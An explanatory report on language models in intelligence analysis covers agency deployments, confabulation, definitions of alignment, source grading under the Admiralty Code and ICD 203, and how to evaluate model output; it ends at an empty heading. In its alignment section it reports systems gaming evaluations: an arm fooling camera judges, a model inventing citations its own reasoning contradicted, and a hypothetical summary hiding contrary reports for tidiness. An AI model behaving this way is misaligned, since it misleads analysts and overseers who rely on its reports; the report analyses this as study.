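# Aligning language models for intelligence and defence work

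## What do agencies use language models for, and what would it mean to align them?

A large language model is a neural network that developers train first to predict text and then to follow instructions. Intelligence and defence agencies use, or plan to use, these models to translate foreign material, sort reports, summarise files and draft judgements for presidents and commanders. Alignment is the degree to which a model pursues the objectives its developers and authorised users intend. It is separate from skill, because a model can have either without the other. Most public evidence about both comes from unclassified tests, because agencies publish little about how their own tools perform.

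### From raw reporting to an assessment

In *AI and expertise*, Martin describes intelligence as something decision-makers delegate. (Martin is the pen name of a counterintelligence analyst whose article the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence carries.) A minister cannot sit in on a foreign government's deliberations or inspect its missile sites, so an intelligence service gathers information and interprets it on the minister's behalf.

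An agency that wants to know whether a foreign army has moved a particular brigade up to the border starts by collecting information. A recruited source passes on what he heard in the barracks, a satellite photographs a rail yard, and a listening station records radio traffic. Little of this is usable as it stands, so in the processing step linguists and technicians transcribe, translate and label it, and set most of it aside. An all-source analyst, who combines every kind of reporting, then decides which items to believe, considers what else could explain them (such as an exercise or a feint), and writes an assessment that states how sure he or she is. In the United States, that assessment has to meet the nine analytic tradecraft standards of Intelligence Community Directive 203. The agency then delivers it as a paper or a briefing, which usually prompts new questions.

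Agencies can use a model at almost any stage of intelligence work, and the stage affects how easily people can catch its errors. If the model mistranslates a verb during processing, all later work relies on that translation, and an analyst who does not read the language has no easy way to notice the mistake. If it sorts incoming traffic and ranks the one important message at number 4,000, nobody may ever open it. If it writes a bad paragraph in a draft assessment, at least a person who knows the subject will read it.

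Agencies first used language models to process intelligence. An Aspen Institute paper (2024) listed triage, translation and transcription among the CIA's uses of AI, and gave the agency's OSIRIS platform as its main example. Agencies were slower to use the models for analysis. The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American policy group that wants the government to adopt AI faster, complained in *The Future of Intelligence Analysis* (2024) that analytic managers had banned generative AI or confined it to narrow jobs such as summarising documents.

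Some writers want to change the sequence itself. The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle* points out that finished papers mostly leave out the hypotheses an analyst rejected and the doubts he or she had about a source. It argues that with AI tools an analyst could record every step, and the product could become a searchable log of the analysis. *Spycraft and Intelligence in the AI Era* (2025) goes further and proposes that collection, analysis and dissemination run at the same time. Both are proposals, and officials have so far mostly described models helping with individual steps of the old sequence.

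### How a model works, and why it makes things up

Developers split a large body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network reads a stretch of tokens and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Training then adjusts the network's parameters to reduce −log p(next token | tokens so far), averaged over the whole body of text. This penalty is small when the model gave the real next token a high probability and large when it gave it a low one. Whatever the model learns about grammar or geography, it learns because doing so lowers the penalty, not because anyone wrote rules about them.

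The result continues text well but does not reliably answer questions, so developers train it further. People write example answers and rank the network's attempts, and the developers train it towards the answers people prefer. Reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for completing tasks such as solving a mathematics problem or getting a program to run, has also become more important since late 2024, according to *Off Target* (2026), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The finished network may have trillions of parameters, and engineers cannot tell what it will do by inspecting them the way they might by reading the code of conventional software.

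Confabulation, which many people call hallucination, is fluent and plausible output that no evidence supports. The training objective makes it unsurprising, because the formula above has no term for truth. When the training text covers a subject many times, the likely continuation is mostly the true one. The model must still assign probabilities to continuations on thinly covered subjects, and the likeliest sentence about an obscure garrison commander has the usual form, with a rank, a date and a previous posting. Later training can teach a model to admit ignorance, or to answer anyway if graders prefer full answers. The subjects of intelligence questions are thinly covered almost by definition, since agencies collect in secret what they could not find in public.

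Retrieval-augmented generation is the usual remedy. The system searches a store of documents for passages relevant to the question, then gives them to the model with instructions to answer from them, normally with citations. An agency can add this morning's cables to the store without retraining the model, and an analyst can check the answer against the cited report. But the search can miss the relevant document, and the model can cite a passage that does not support its claim or fill a gap from its training without saying so. If the retrieved report is false, a faithful summary will repeat the error.

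### What the agencies say they are doing in late 2026

The fullest public account of the CIA's plans for AI is a speech that its deputy director, Michael Ellis, gave at an SCSP event on 9 April 2026. According to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026), he said that the agency had more than 300 AI projects in the previous year and had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. He also said that "AI co-workers" inside the analysts' software would help to draft key judgments, edit for clarity and compare drafts with tradecraft standards. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) reports that these are due in all of the agency's analytic platforms within two years. Ellis expects that, within a decade, officers will manage teams of AI agents, which are models that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision.

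Ellis also said that the co-worker "won't do the thinking for our analysts". That may be hard to ensure. Key judgments are the few sentences at the start of an assessment, and they are often all that a busy reader reads. An analyst who starts from a machine's draft of them is already deciding whether to depart from an existing answer.

Accounts of the first report differ on how much humans were involved. Semafor describes it as written without human involvement, and The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*, relaying Politico, calls it "fully autonomous". SCSP's *AI+Intelligence Summit*, the host's own summary of the day, calls it "AI-assisted", which could describe almost anything. None of these accounts states what the report was about, which model wrote it, or whether anyone checked it before it went out. A personal blog post, Legal Tech Monitor's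 *The Silent Revolution* (2026), places it in the Directorate of Operations, the part of the CIA that runs human sources, but this is a weak source and nothing else confirms it. If it is right, the milestone is smaller than the headlines suggest. That directorate's reports are ordinarily the raw material of analysis, and turning a case officer's notes into a standard report is much easier than judging what a foreign government will do next.

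The figure of 300 projects is similarly uncertain. Defense One reports that the agency "had" them, while The Decoder reports that it "tested" them and gives data processing and translation as examples. Neither description shows how many analysts now depend on one.

The CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, returned to the subject in a speech on 30 June, published as *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit* (CIA, 2026). He spoke mainly about speed. Buying a new piece of technology for the whole agency used to take as long as 24 months on average, plus at least nine more for a security assessment. The CIA now aims to complete most acquisitions within six months, and it had made nearly 400 in half a year. Ratcliffe said the agency would take "smart risks" and correct course as it went, and that good intelligence would always need human judgement. He gave no error rates and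 did not compare analysts who have the tools with analysts who do not, and neither did Ellis in any of the published accounts of his speech.

The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications and protects American codes, has the larger sorting problem. *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the agency's cybersecurity chief expects AI to do "much faster" what now takes days or weeks. The agency also plans a reorganisation, starting in October 2026, that would create five mission centres, one of them for AI (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA plans major reorganization with new AI, China and cyber centers*). Former and current officials described the plan to the press anonymously, and Infobae's *La Agencia de Seguridad Nacional de Estados Unidos inicia una histórica reestructuración* (2026) notes that it was unclear whether the new centres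 would replace existing divisions or sit on top of them. A desktop assistant called "Ask Mary" is reportedly already in use, but this claim is tentative because it comes from RedState's *NSA to Undergo Massive, 'Aggressive' Restructuring to Focus on China and AI* (2026), in which a partisan site quotes another outlet's report.

The NSA's deputy director, Kosiba, has said that the agency wants access to all models and that people give final approval on whether its AI systems comply with the law. GovCIO's *Defense Intel Agencies Use AI to Counter Advances by Iran, China* also reports him saying that the aim is to enhance analysts, not replace them. As well as being a customer, the NSA has a key role in the government's voluntary programme for testing companies' models, according to *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

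So there is decent evidence that the agencies are buying, reorganising and deploying, and almost none in public about whether the assessments get better.

### What "aligned" could mean

An early attempt to say what an intelligence service should want from a model appears in techUK's *Large language models and intelligence analysis*, a British article of 2023 on the website of a technology trade body. It saw five uses: office productivity, software and cybersecurity, drafting reports, searching for knowledge across large collections, and text analytics. On the third it was cautious. It compared the model to an extremely junior analyst and thought it unlikely that anyone would trust one with finished reporting for the foreseeable future. (Whether the CIA's report of 2026 overturns this depends on the questions nobody has answered about it.)

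The article argued that models had to improve on three "alignment criteria" before they could enter everyday work. Helpfulness meant following the user's instructions. Honesty meant avoiding convincing but wrong answers, which are most dangerous when the user has less knowledge than the model. Harmlessness meant avoiding biased or toxic output, and also errors that lead a user to do something damaging. The article also listed requirements that come more directly from intelligence work. A model should resist tampering, give sources that an analyst can verify and, when asked, identify the facts it relies on and the evidence for and against its conclusion. It should also take in new information quickly, because its training data stops at a certain date.

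This still works fairly well as a buyer's checklist, and retrieval now provides part of what it requires. But it is a loose definition of alignment, because it counts ordinary mistakes as alignment failures. By this definition, a model that misreads a smudged date and reports the wrong day has failed on honesty, even though its training did not give it a wrong goal.

CNAS use the word more narrowly, calling a system aligned if it pursues the intended objective and misaligned if it has learned to optimise for something else. In one of their laboratory examples, researchers trained a robotic arm to grasp objects, with people judging success through a camera. The arm learned to place its hand between the camera and the object so that it appeared to be grasping. In another, an agent learned to reach a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the course. When the researchers moved the coin,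 the agent still ran to the right. The working paper suggests an analytic counterpart to the robotic arm, a model that learns to make its analysis appear rigorous.

A better model will help if the problem is a lack of skill, but if the model has learned the wrong objective, a better one may pursue that objective more effectively. Random mistakes also tend to show up in testing, whereas the agent that ran right scored perfectly as long as the coin stayed where it was. From outside, a wrong objective can be hard to distinguish from confabulation. CNAS cites tests in which GPT-5, a 2025 model, gave users invented facts and citations that its own written reasoning contradicted. To a reader, such a citation looks the same as one the model produced by mistake.

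CNAS also doubts that the three traits carry over to secret work. An agency's model will have to withhold information from people without clearance, and may have to help with deception that protects an operation. It must do these things only when someone with authority asks, which is harder to train than general good behaviour. A definition of alignment that uses the word "intended" also has to specify whose intentions count, because a developer and a government customer may intend different things. Anthropic and the Pentagon, for example, fell out in early 2026 over limits on the use of Anthropic's models.

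The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026, quoted by CNAS, accepts that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." Whether this trade is sensible depends a good deal on what "alignment" means here. Commanders already use instruments that are sometimes wrong, but an instrument that has passed its tests and whose errors all lean the same way poses a different risk.

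The example of the brigade at the border can show how a model might meet one definition of alignment and fail another. Suppose a model receives forty reports on the brigade and an instruction to summarise them on one page. Thirty-six suggest that the brigade has moved. Four, from a source with good access, describe the trains as empty. The model writes a clear, well-organised summary in which every sentence is true and every citation leads to the right report, but it omits those four reports because graders in training preferred tidy summaries. By the British article's criteria the model does well, since it followed the instruction and asserted nothing false. (One could fail it on harmlessness, but only after somebody had acted on the summary and regretted it.) By the narrower definition it is misaligned, because the analyst wanted the state of the evidence and the model was optimising for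 tidiness, even though the two usually look the same.

Suppose an officer without the right clearance asks the same model whether a human source has reported on the brigade, and the model deflects, as the agency instructed. The model is behaving as intended, but it is neither helpful to the officer nor entirely honest. The four missing reports are the harder failure to catch, because someone would have to go back through all forty and judge which sources were credible.

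## How do analysts grade sources, and how well does the grading work?

Many of the forty reports on the brigade would carry a short code, such as B2. The letter grades the source, and the number grades the report itself. British naval intelligence devised this scheme, the Admiralty Code, during the Second World War, and NATO still uses it. It lets whoever handled a report pass a judgement on it to the analyst who uses it, often without the two speaking.

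### The letter and the number

The letter stands for source reliability, or how far an analyst can trust the source. The number stands for information credibility, or how likely this one report is to be true. A NATO standard of January 2003 defined every grade, and Dragos reproduced the definitions in a post to a research working group. The labels below are NATO's, and the explanations are paraphrases.

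| Letter | Label | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | A tried source that users can depend on with confidence |
| B | Usually reliable | A source with past successes, but some doubt in a particular case |
| C | Fairly reliable | A source of occasional past reports that merits some confidence |
| D | Not usually reliable | A source that has proved unreliable more often than not |
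| E | Unreliable | A source whose past reports have earned no confidence at all |
| F | Reliability cannot be judged | A source nobody has used before |

| Number | Label | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Confirmed by other sources | The report certainly has a different origin from existing information on the subject |
| 2 | Probably true | Nobody can guarantee a separate origin, but earlier reports make it likely enough |
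| 3 | Possibly true | Confirmation is thin, but the report fits the target's known behaviour |
| 4 | Doubtful | The report tends to conflict with that behaviour |
| 5 | Improbable | The report contradicts earlier information, or conflicts sharply with known behaviour |
| 6 | Truth cannot be judged | The report is so new that there is nothing to compare it with |

F and 6 come last but are not the worst grades. They mean that the evaluator does not know.

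A later draft of NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Intelligence Procedures* relabels the number rating 1 as "Completely credible". It also applies the letter rating to a "collection capability" instead of a source, so the rating can cover a radar as well as a person. For a sensor, the evaluator relies on what engineers know about its accuracy. Under both versions, evaluators should judge the letter and the number independently.

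The number scale mixes two criteria. Grades 1 and 2 depend on corroboration, meaning support from a source whose errors are independent of the first source's, while 3, 4 and 5 depend on how well the report fits what the agency already believes. An accurate report of something unprecedented can therefore earn a 4 or a 5. *From Unreliable Sources*, a philosophical critique of how agencies judge human sources, cites the Israeli analysts who disregarded human sources warning of Egypt's attack in 1973. It attributes their mistake to their prior beliefs, not to the grading code, but an officer who applied the code's definitions faithfully could also give an accurate warning a poor grade.

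### One report, graded B2

Suppose the recruited source in the barracks reports that the brigade's first battalion left by rail on Tuesday night. The officer grading the report first grades the source. He has been reporting for three years and has mostly been right, though he was wrong about a general's visit. That record leaves some doubt, so he gets a B. The officer also considers the source's access, as the NATO draft advises. The source works in the motor pool, where he can watch vehicles leave.

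The officer then grades the report separately from the man's record. Two earlier reports also describe the battalion boarding a train, but one came from a railway clerk who drinks with the source, and the other has no stated origin. If the officer were certain that the new report had a separate origin, he or she would grade it 1. The officer cannot be sure of that, but thinks the reports are good enough to make the movement likely, and grades the new one 2. If the same man had described a missile nobody had heard of, his report would have been graded B6.

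The analyst receives the text with "B2" beside it. According to *The Admiralty Code / NATO 6x6 System*, a newsletter article by pangearesearch, this tells her before she reads the report that the source has a good record, the report fits with other reporting, and nobody has confirmed it independently. She does not know about the clerk, so she may count one witness as three. NATO warns of a related problem, circular reporting, in which several units pass on one source's report until it looks like many. She also cannot tell that the man earned his B by watching lorries, which matters if his report also says that the brigade will attack.

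### The nine standards of ICD 203

The Admiralty Code grades the material that goes into an assessment. In the United States, Intelligence Community Directive 203 sets rules for the assessment itself. It grew out of a failure. As McMahon (2024), in *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI*, recounts, Congress passed a law in 2004 after the faulty 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes, and the law led to formal analytic standards. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the American agencies, first issued the directive in 2007. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015) is the revised version, with some later amendments. Its nine tradecraft standards require an analytic product to:

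1. describe the quality and credibility of its sources, data and methods;
2. express and explain the uncertainty in its major judgements;
3. distinguish the underlying intelligence from the analysts' assumptions and judgements;
4. analyse alternatives;
5. show its relevance to the customer and address implications;
6. argue clearly and logically;
7. explain how its judgements have changed or stayed the same;
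8. make accurate judgements and assessments;
9. use visual information where appropriate.

The first standard covers similar ground to the Admiralty Code, but it calls for a description. An analyst might have to explain a source's access, motivation, expertise or possible bias, as well as the age of the information and the chance of deception. She should also mention the railway clerk if she knows about him.

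An analytic product can follow the procedural rules closely and still be wrong. In *How do we know if an intelligence analytic product is good?*, Riehle (2025) identifies three tests that agencies have used: whether the analysis met tradecraft standards, was accurate, and made a difference to a decision-maker. He considers all three imperfect.

For the second standard, the directive fixes the meaning of seven probability phrases, each with an approved alternative.

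| Phrase | Alternative | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

Other organisations divide the probability scale differently. The NATO draft has five bands, and its "even chance" runs from 40% to 60%. An event with a 57% chance is therefore "likely" in an American paper but an "even chance" in a NATO one.

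### Likelihood and confidence

These phrases describe how likely an event is, while confidence describes how good the analyst's grounds are for the judgement. A fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, and anyone who has examined it can hold that estimate with high confidence. An analyst with one B2 report and a cloudy satellite picture might also give a 50% chance that the brigade has moved, but with low confidence, because a clear picture tomorrow could move the estimate close to 0% or 100%. ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse them.

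Probability and confidence are still connected. In a paper finished in 2019, National Intelligence University (2024) gives an example with two invented countries. An analyst can sensibly write that Sylvania will probably invade Freedonia tomorrow and that she has moderate confidence in this. It makes no sense for her to write that Sylvania will almost certainly invade and that she has low confidence, because being nearly certain of an invasion involves claiming to have good grounds.

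The paper also found that agencies did not agree on what confidence meant. Most used the same three levels (high, moderate and low) and gave the most weight to the quality of the sources. Some also considered the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the potential for deception. Most products seemed to default to "moderate". The disagreement continued after the guidance was revised in 2015, and the university's researchers thought the agencies should consider dropping confidence levels altogether.

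### What experiments have found

NATO's instruction to judge the source and the report independently appears hard to follow. *The effect of source reliability and information credibility on judgments of information* (Kelly, Budescu and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1968 study in which people mostly gave matching grades, such as A1, B2 and C3. This alone is weak evidence of a problem, because reliable sources presumably do send more accurate reports. A 1978 study is more concerning because it suggested that people used the source's reliability to judge the report's credibility, though not the reverse. If so, the credibility number partly repeats the reliability letter, and an analyst who treats the two parts of a B2 grade as independent evidence counts the source's reliability twice.

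There may also be a bureaucratic reason for the pattern. *From Unreliable Sources* cites a suggestion by the researchers Irwin and Mandel that B2 is reportedly the most common grade because it makes a report sound valuable without making the officer sound overconfident.

The people who read the grades are not very consistent either. In a 1975 experiment that Kelly and colleagues describe, Samet gave US Army captains pairs of graded reports and asked which of two camps was more likely to be attacked, then asked them to assign a probability to each grade. For example, a captain who chose the camp with an A3 report over the one with a C1 report should have given A3 the higher probability. In a third of cases, the captains gave the two grades equal probabilities or reversed their order, and nearly all of them did so at least some of the time.

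In 2023 Mandel, Irwin, Dhami and Budescu reported two small experiments, with 57 analysts in total, on whether analysts interpret a grade less consistently when its letter and number conflict. The analysts estimated how likely information with a given grade was to be accurate, and saw some of the grades twice. Their two estimates for the same grade were closer together when the letter and number agreed, as in A1 or E5, than when they conflicted, as in A5 or E1.

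Kelly and colleagues, who include three of the same researchers, suspected that the scoring had produced this result. The 2023 formula tended to give low error scores when a person's two answers lay near either end of the scale, which is where people put A1 and E5. The new study used a different formula and larger samples of 74 analysts (52 Canadian and 22 British) and 175 members of the public in Canada and the United States. Each participant saw six grades with no report attached. For each grade, they used a slider from 0 to 100 to rate how accurate, informative and trustworthy such information would be, and how likely they would be to use it. They answered every question twice except the one about trustworthiness.

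With the new formula, the earlier pattern disappeared. The analysts were most consistent on grades whose letter and number were only partly mismatched, such as A3, and least consistent on A1 and E5. Members of the public were also most consistent on the partly mismatched grades, but only the difference from A5 and E1 was statistically significant. When the researchers rescored the 2023 data, consistency was again highest for the partly mismatched grades.

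The new formula mildly penalises answers near the ends of the scale, so the results may not mean that clear grades confuse people. The researchers therefore also compared grades that people tend to place near the middle. In the 2023 data, answers about C3 were significantly more consistent than answers about E1, but not significantly more consistent than answers about A5. It is still unclear whether conflict between the letter and the number makes people less consistent.

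When the grades for a source and its information conflict, people's judgements depend on what they are asked. An A5 report comes from an excellent source but contradicts what the agency already has. An E1 report comes from a source with a terrible record, but other sources confirm it. The analysts rated E1 information as slightly more accurate than A5, while the public's ratings did not differ significantly. Yet both groups rated A5 information as more trustworthy, even though the question was about the information and not its source. A supervisor who asks whether a report can be trusted may therefore get a different answer from one who asks whether it is true.

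The similarity between the two groups suggests that professional training adds little here, but 38% of the analysts had not reported knowing the scales beforehand. Working analysts also see a grade attached to a report on a particular subject. More fundamentally, the captains and the participants in both later studies said what a grade meant to them, but nobody compared their answers with events, so these experiments cannot show whether B2 reports turn out to be true more often than C3 reports.

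### Should numbers replace the code?

Critics complain first that the labels are vague. One officer's "usually reliable" may mean right nine times in ten, and another's may mean six. They also object that the code gives no way to combine the two grades, so an analyst cannot tell whether B3 is better than C2. *From Unreliable Sources* proposes Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence:

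P(moved | report) = P(report | moved) × P(moved) ÷ P(report)

On this reading, the number in the code roughly corresponds to P(moved), the probability, before the new report arrives, that the brigade has moved. The letter corresponds to P(report | moved), the probability that the source would report a movement if the brigade had moved. Officers who use the code write down a version of both but never multiply them, and they leave out P(report), the probability of receiving such a report whether or not the brigade has moved.

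An officer might give a B to two sources with different false alarm rates, even though the same report from each should change an analyst's estimate by different amounts. Suppose, using invented figures, that the analyst starts with a 20% chance that a brigade has moved. The first source would report a real movement 80% of the time, and would mistakenly report one 10% of the time when nothing had happened. P(report) is then 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.24, and a report raises the chance that the brigade has moved to 0.16 ÷ 0.24, or about 67%. If the second source is equally likely to report a real movement but is excitable and gives false alarms 40% of the time, the same report raises the chance only to 33%.

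A second source as good as the calmer man raises the chance from 67% to about 94% if he is independent. If he only repeats what the calmer man told him, the chance stays at 67%. The critique therefore recommends that analysts trace how information reached each source. If a source passes on 90% of what he hears accurately, but what he hears is only 50% reliable, his report is 45% reliable.

Independent agreement can make up for poor sources. If two people who have never communicated give the same seven-digit number, the odds against coincidence are ten million to one, and an analyst should look for a common origin even if both insist they were guessing. Chance agreement is far more likely on a yes-or-no question, where the probability that independent sources all say "yes" by guessing falls below 1% only once there are seven of them.

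Detail should make analysts more doubtful of a report when it all comes from a single source. "Curveball", an Iraqi defector, gave German intelligence an elaborate account of mobile biological weapons laboratories. Before he spoke, the claim that Iraq had mobile laboratories was less probable than the vaguer claim that it had some biological weapons, and no independent witness supported him. American and German officials believed him partly because his story was so detailed.

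The usual objection to this approach is that the numbers are imprecise or even arbitrary. *From Unreliable Sources* replies that precision is unnecessary when the hypotheses are far enough apart. That works for the seven-digit number, but much less well for a single report from the barracks, where the conclusion moved from 67% to 33% depending on the false-alarm rate, which no one could measure from a few dozen past reports.

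Defenders of the code say it is convenient. The whole evaluation fits into two characters, as pangearesearch points out. SANS, a training company, adds that a common format let people compare reports of the same observation that had arrived weeks or months apart. These are informal sources, but the argument is reasonable. An officer with sixty reports to read in a morning will not estimate a false-alarm rate for each one, and even a crude grade helps an analyst decide what to read first.

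The code's speed is a weaker defence when the analyst has to combine reports into a judgement. A shared code helps only if people interpret it the same way, and even individual captains in Samet's study interpreted it inconsistently. Kelly and colleagues want researchers to test the code against alternatives, including a nine-category grid that labels the source honest, imprecise or dishonest and the content true, indeterminate or false. The critics have shown that the code loses information, but without such tests they have not shown that busy officers would do better with numbers.

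### What the code assumes about a source

This grading system was developed for human sources and, later, sensors, which matters for anyone who wants to grade a language model's output the same way. Grades A to E require a record of the source's past reports and assume that it predicts the next one, while F is for sources without a record. An adversary can exploit this assumption by feeding an agency true but trivial reports through one source until the source earns a good grade, then sending an important false report through the same source.

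A grade also means little without some idea of what the source has access to. If a source in the motor pool moves to headquarters, his old record is little help in judging how well he understands war plans. A source's motives matter too, because they can explain why he would say something untrue and why several sources might give the same false report. Iraqi opposition sources shared an interest in persuading foreign governments that Iraq had banned weapons, so their agreement was weak evidence that it did.

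The code also depends on the source having a stable identity. The officer gave the B to a particular man, based on three years of his reports. If the other side arrests him and keeps sending messages in his name, those messages will carry the same B until somebody notices.

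## Can a language model's output be graded like a human source?

An agency could perhaps give a language model a letter grade, as it does a human source, by counting how often the model's reports turn out to be right. Three former intelligence officers have argued for handling models in roughly this way, but a retired CIA instructor thinks the usual methods for judging sources fail when there is no person behind the text. Much of the disagreement depends on which part of a model's output an analyst is trying to grade.

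### Running a model like a source

*A Spy's Guide to Running AI*, by O'Neil, Lawler and Mears, describes sources that two of the three officers handled early in their careers. The sources were well placed and articulate, and for months everything they reported checked out. But they had also learnt what their handlers wanted to hear, and they filled gaps in their knowledge with inference until some of their reporting was wrong. The officers see the same pattern in generative AI, which they say gives "reports" rather than answers.

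Their advice follows the stages of working with a human source. An organisation should choose a model by its record on the specific task, and find out where it tends to confabulate, how recent its training is, and whether it answers "I don't know" when it lacks information. Users should then question it in stages. A user might ask what a sceptic would weigh against a recommendation, rather than "What should we do?", and then ask what the answer assumes and what would change it. Someone should write up each exchange, as a case officer does after meeting a source. The write-up has seven steps, shown here with an invented example about the brigade.

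| Step | What the analyst records | In the brigade case |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | The question that needs an answer | Has the brigade moved to the border since Monday? |
| Prompt | The exact words given to the model | "List every report on the brigade's location, with dates, and summarise." |
| Output | What the model produced | A list of eleven reports and a sentence saying that the brigade is at the border |
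| Source check | Which parts are reliable, uncertain or unsupported | Ten entries match the reports, one date is wrong, and no report mentions the border |
| Human judgement | What the analyst believes, independently of the model | Part of the brigade has probably left its barracks |
| Action | What happens next | Request a new satellite picture of the barracks |
| Review | Whether the model's analysis held up | The picture shows that one battalion has gone |

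O'Neil and colleagues think the review is the step organisations skip most often, even though it shows whether the model deserves its reputation. When a provider updates the model, they would treat it as a new source and test it again. They would stop relying on a model, or "burn" it, if its known failures kept overlapping with the most important questions, or if it made a serious error that nobody could explain. They might start again if they found that the users' own prompts had been shaping the answers.

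This advice is sensible, and much of it would apply to any source that is often right and always fluent. The article offers no evidence that teams who follow it make fewer mistakes. The advice is also about how to manage a source, so an agency could adopt all of it without settling whether a grade means the same thing for a model as for a person.

### How far the analogy goes

A human source in a motor pool can see the lorries leave, but a language model cannot observe events itself. It depends on the people who wrote its training text and any documents supplied by a user or retrieval system. If it writes that a battalion left on Tuesday, the claim rests either on an observation recorded in those texts or on no observation at all. An analyst who files the model's summary beside the original report has recorded one observation twice, which is the circular reporting that NATO warns about.

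In one respect, a model's record is easier to establish than a person's. An agency can put a thousand questions with known answers to a model in an afternoon, which no officer can do with a human source. The test would show how often the model asserts true claims and how often it asserts false ones. Critics of the Admiralty Code want these two measures for human sources but can rarely get them.

However, a model's record on one task may be a poor guide to its performance on another. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to choose the better of two responses to a prompt. The three models averaged 92% accuracy on 400 pairs from one dataset and 71% on 300 pairs from another. Some of the drop may reflect unclear reference answers, since people can reasonably disagree about which response is better. Still, the task was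 nominally the same both times, and a letter grade based on the first dataset would have misled anyone working with the second.

A model's record can also depend on how a user presents a question. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, reordered the options in 48 graduate-level multiple-choice questions and ran each version 50 times. GPT-4.1's most common answer kept the same content across the different orders for only 56% of the questions, and the figure for the smaller GPT-4.1 mini was 35%. Both models date from 2025, and the study did not cover models trained to reason at length before answering, which may be more consistent. But a test result applies to a model with a particular prompt and settings, so an analyst who rewords the prompt is no longer using exactly the system the agency tested.

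A model's identity is also harder to establish than a person's. A provider can replace a model overnight while keeping its name, and the agency can change the model's standing instructions or document store. O'Neil and colleagues assert that reliability does not carry over after an update, but they do not measure how much it changes. Their rule is still a reasonable default, because nobody can tell what retraining has altered by inspecting the parameters. Unlike with a human source, the agency can keep the old version and give both versions the same test.

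Grading a model on its track record requires knowing which version produced which answer. In Ding's study, 53 participants in a graduate course collected the main results without logging the exact model versions, so Ding had to repeat one comparison on a smaller scale with a known version. An agency using the seven-step record would have the same problem, because the record has no line for the model's version or the documents the model received. A reviewer six months later could not tell whether a good track record belonged to the model now in use.

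Layered questioning also works differently with a model. When an officer asks the man how he knows that the battalion left, he can consult his memory of the evening. A model answers the same question by generating more text, which may give a plausible reason that had little to do with the original answer. The questions can still bring out alternatives and objections the analyst had not considered, but they are a weaker test of whether the first answer was sound. Each question may also hint at the reply the analyst wants, and models tend to agree with their users.

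Barnes (2026), a retired CIA officer who taught tradecraft, rejects the analogy with a human source in *Language Machines*, his review of Leif Weatherby's book of the same name for the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*. Analysts learn to ask who wrote a document and why, and his main objection is that a model's report has no author in any meaningful sense and no motive to uncover. Its biases come from patterns across the training data that nobody can fully trace. He would let analysts use models to generate hypotheses and challenge assumptions, but not to write final estimates, at least until the models can show how they reached their conclusions.

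Barnes is right that the question "What does he gain by telling us this?" has no good equivalent for a model. The three officers would answer that training on human ratings rewards agreeable output, which produces something like a motive to please. An agency can measure that tendency without deciding whether to call it a motive. Barnes's demand for visible reasoning seems to me to serve a different purpose.

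Agencies already rely on human sources whose minds they cannot inspect, and an officer can grade a source B for reliability without checking how he forms his beliefs. Analysts, however, have to show their reasoning. The objection that a model's reasoning cannot be inspected therefore counts more heavily against a model that writes the intelligence estimate than against one that supplies material for it.

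### A witness or an instrument?

*LLM-generated text is not testimony*, an online essay, makes a broader version of Barnes's argument. A person who asserts something stakes some reputation on it, accepts follow-up questions, and can usually say where the claim came from, so other people can trace it back to whoever first made it. In the essay's example, David hears from Carol that Alice is a liar and from Bob that Alice is a cheat. He appears to have two witnesses against Alice, but both are relying on Eve. According to the essay, nobody asserts generated text, its claims can't be traced this way, and it tends to repeat an unsourced consensus.

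This is the same problem as in the railway clerk example, but the original source is harder to find. If Eve's claim appeared on a hundred web pages before training, a model might later present it as common knowledge. With retrieval, the analyst can trace a claim back to the cited report, but this doesn't help with claims that the model supplies from its training.

One reply is that an instrument can be trustworthy without being a witness. A thermometer has no reputation to lose, but people rely on it because someone has compared it with a better thermometer. *Learning from Models*, an undated post on a personal blog, recommends asking how the model was built and what its makers validated it against, instead of whether it can testify. NATO's draft doctrine already grades radars this way.

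The reply works well for narrow tasks. An agency could have linguists translate 500 intercepted messages about military rail traffic, compare the model's translations with theirs, and trust the model on similar messages to the extent that it did well. But a thermometer measures only temperature, over a range its makers have tested, whereas a model will answer almost any question in the same confident prose, whether or not anyone has tested it on that kind of question. An agency cannot run the same test on whether a particular government will invade its neighbour, because it does not have 500 known answers to that question.

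Philosophers have not agreed on how to categorise language models either. Freiman (2023), in *Analysis of Beliefs Acquired from a Conversational AI*, argues that what people learn from these systems should be treated as neither testimony nor the output of an instrument. Iizuka (2024), in *Taking It Not at Face Value*, argues that the instrument category has an intrinsic problem and is also difficult to apply. Magnus (2025), in *On trusting chatbots*, surveys the strategies people use with more familiar sources and concludes that chatbots present a new challenge. An agency can make progress without settling this question, as long as it knows what it has tested and keeps that separate from what it has not tested.

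### Three grades instead of one

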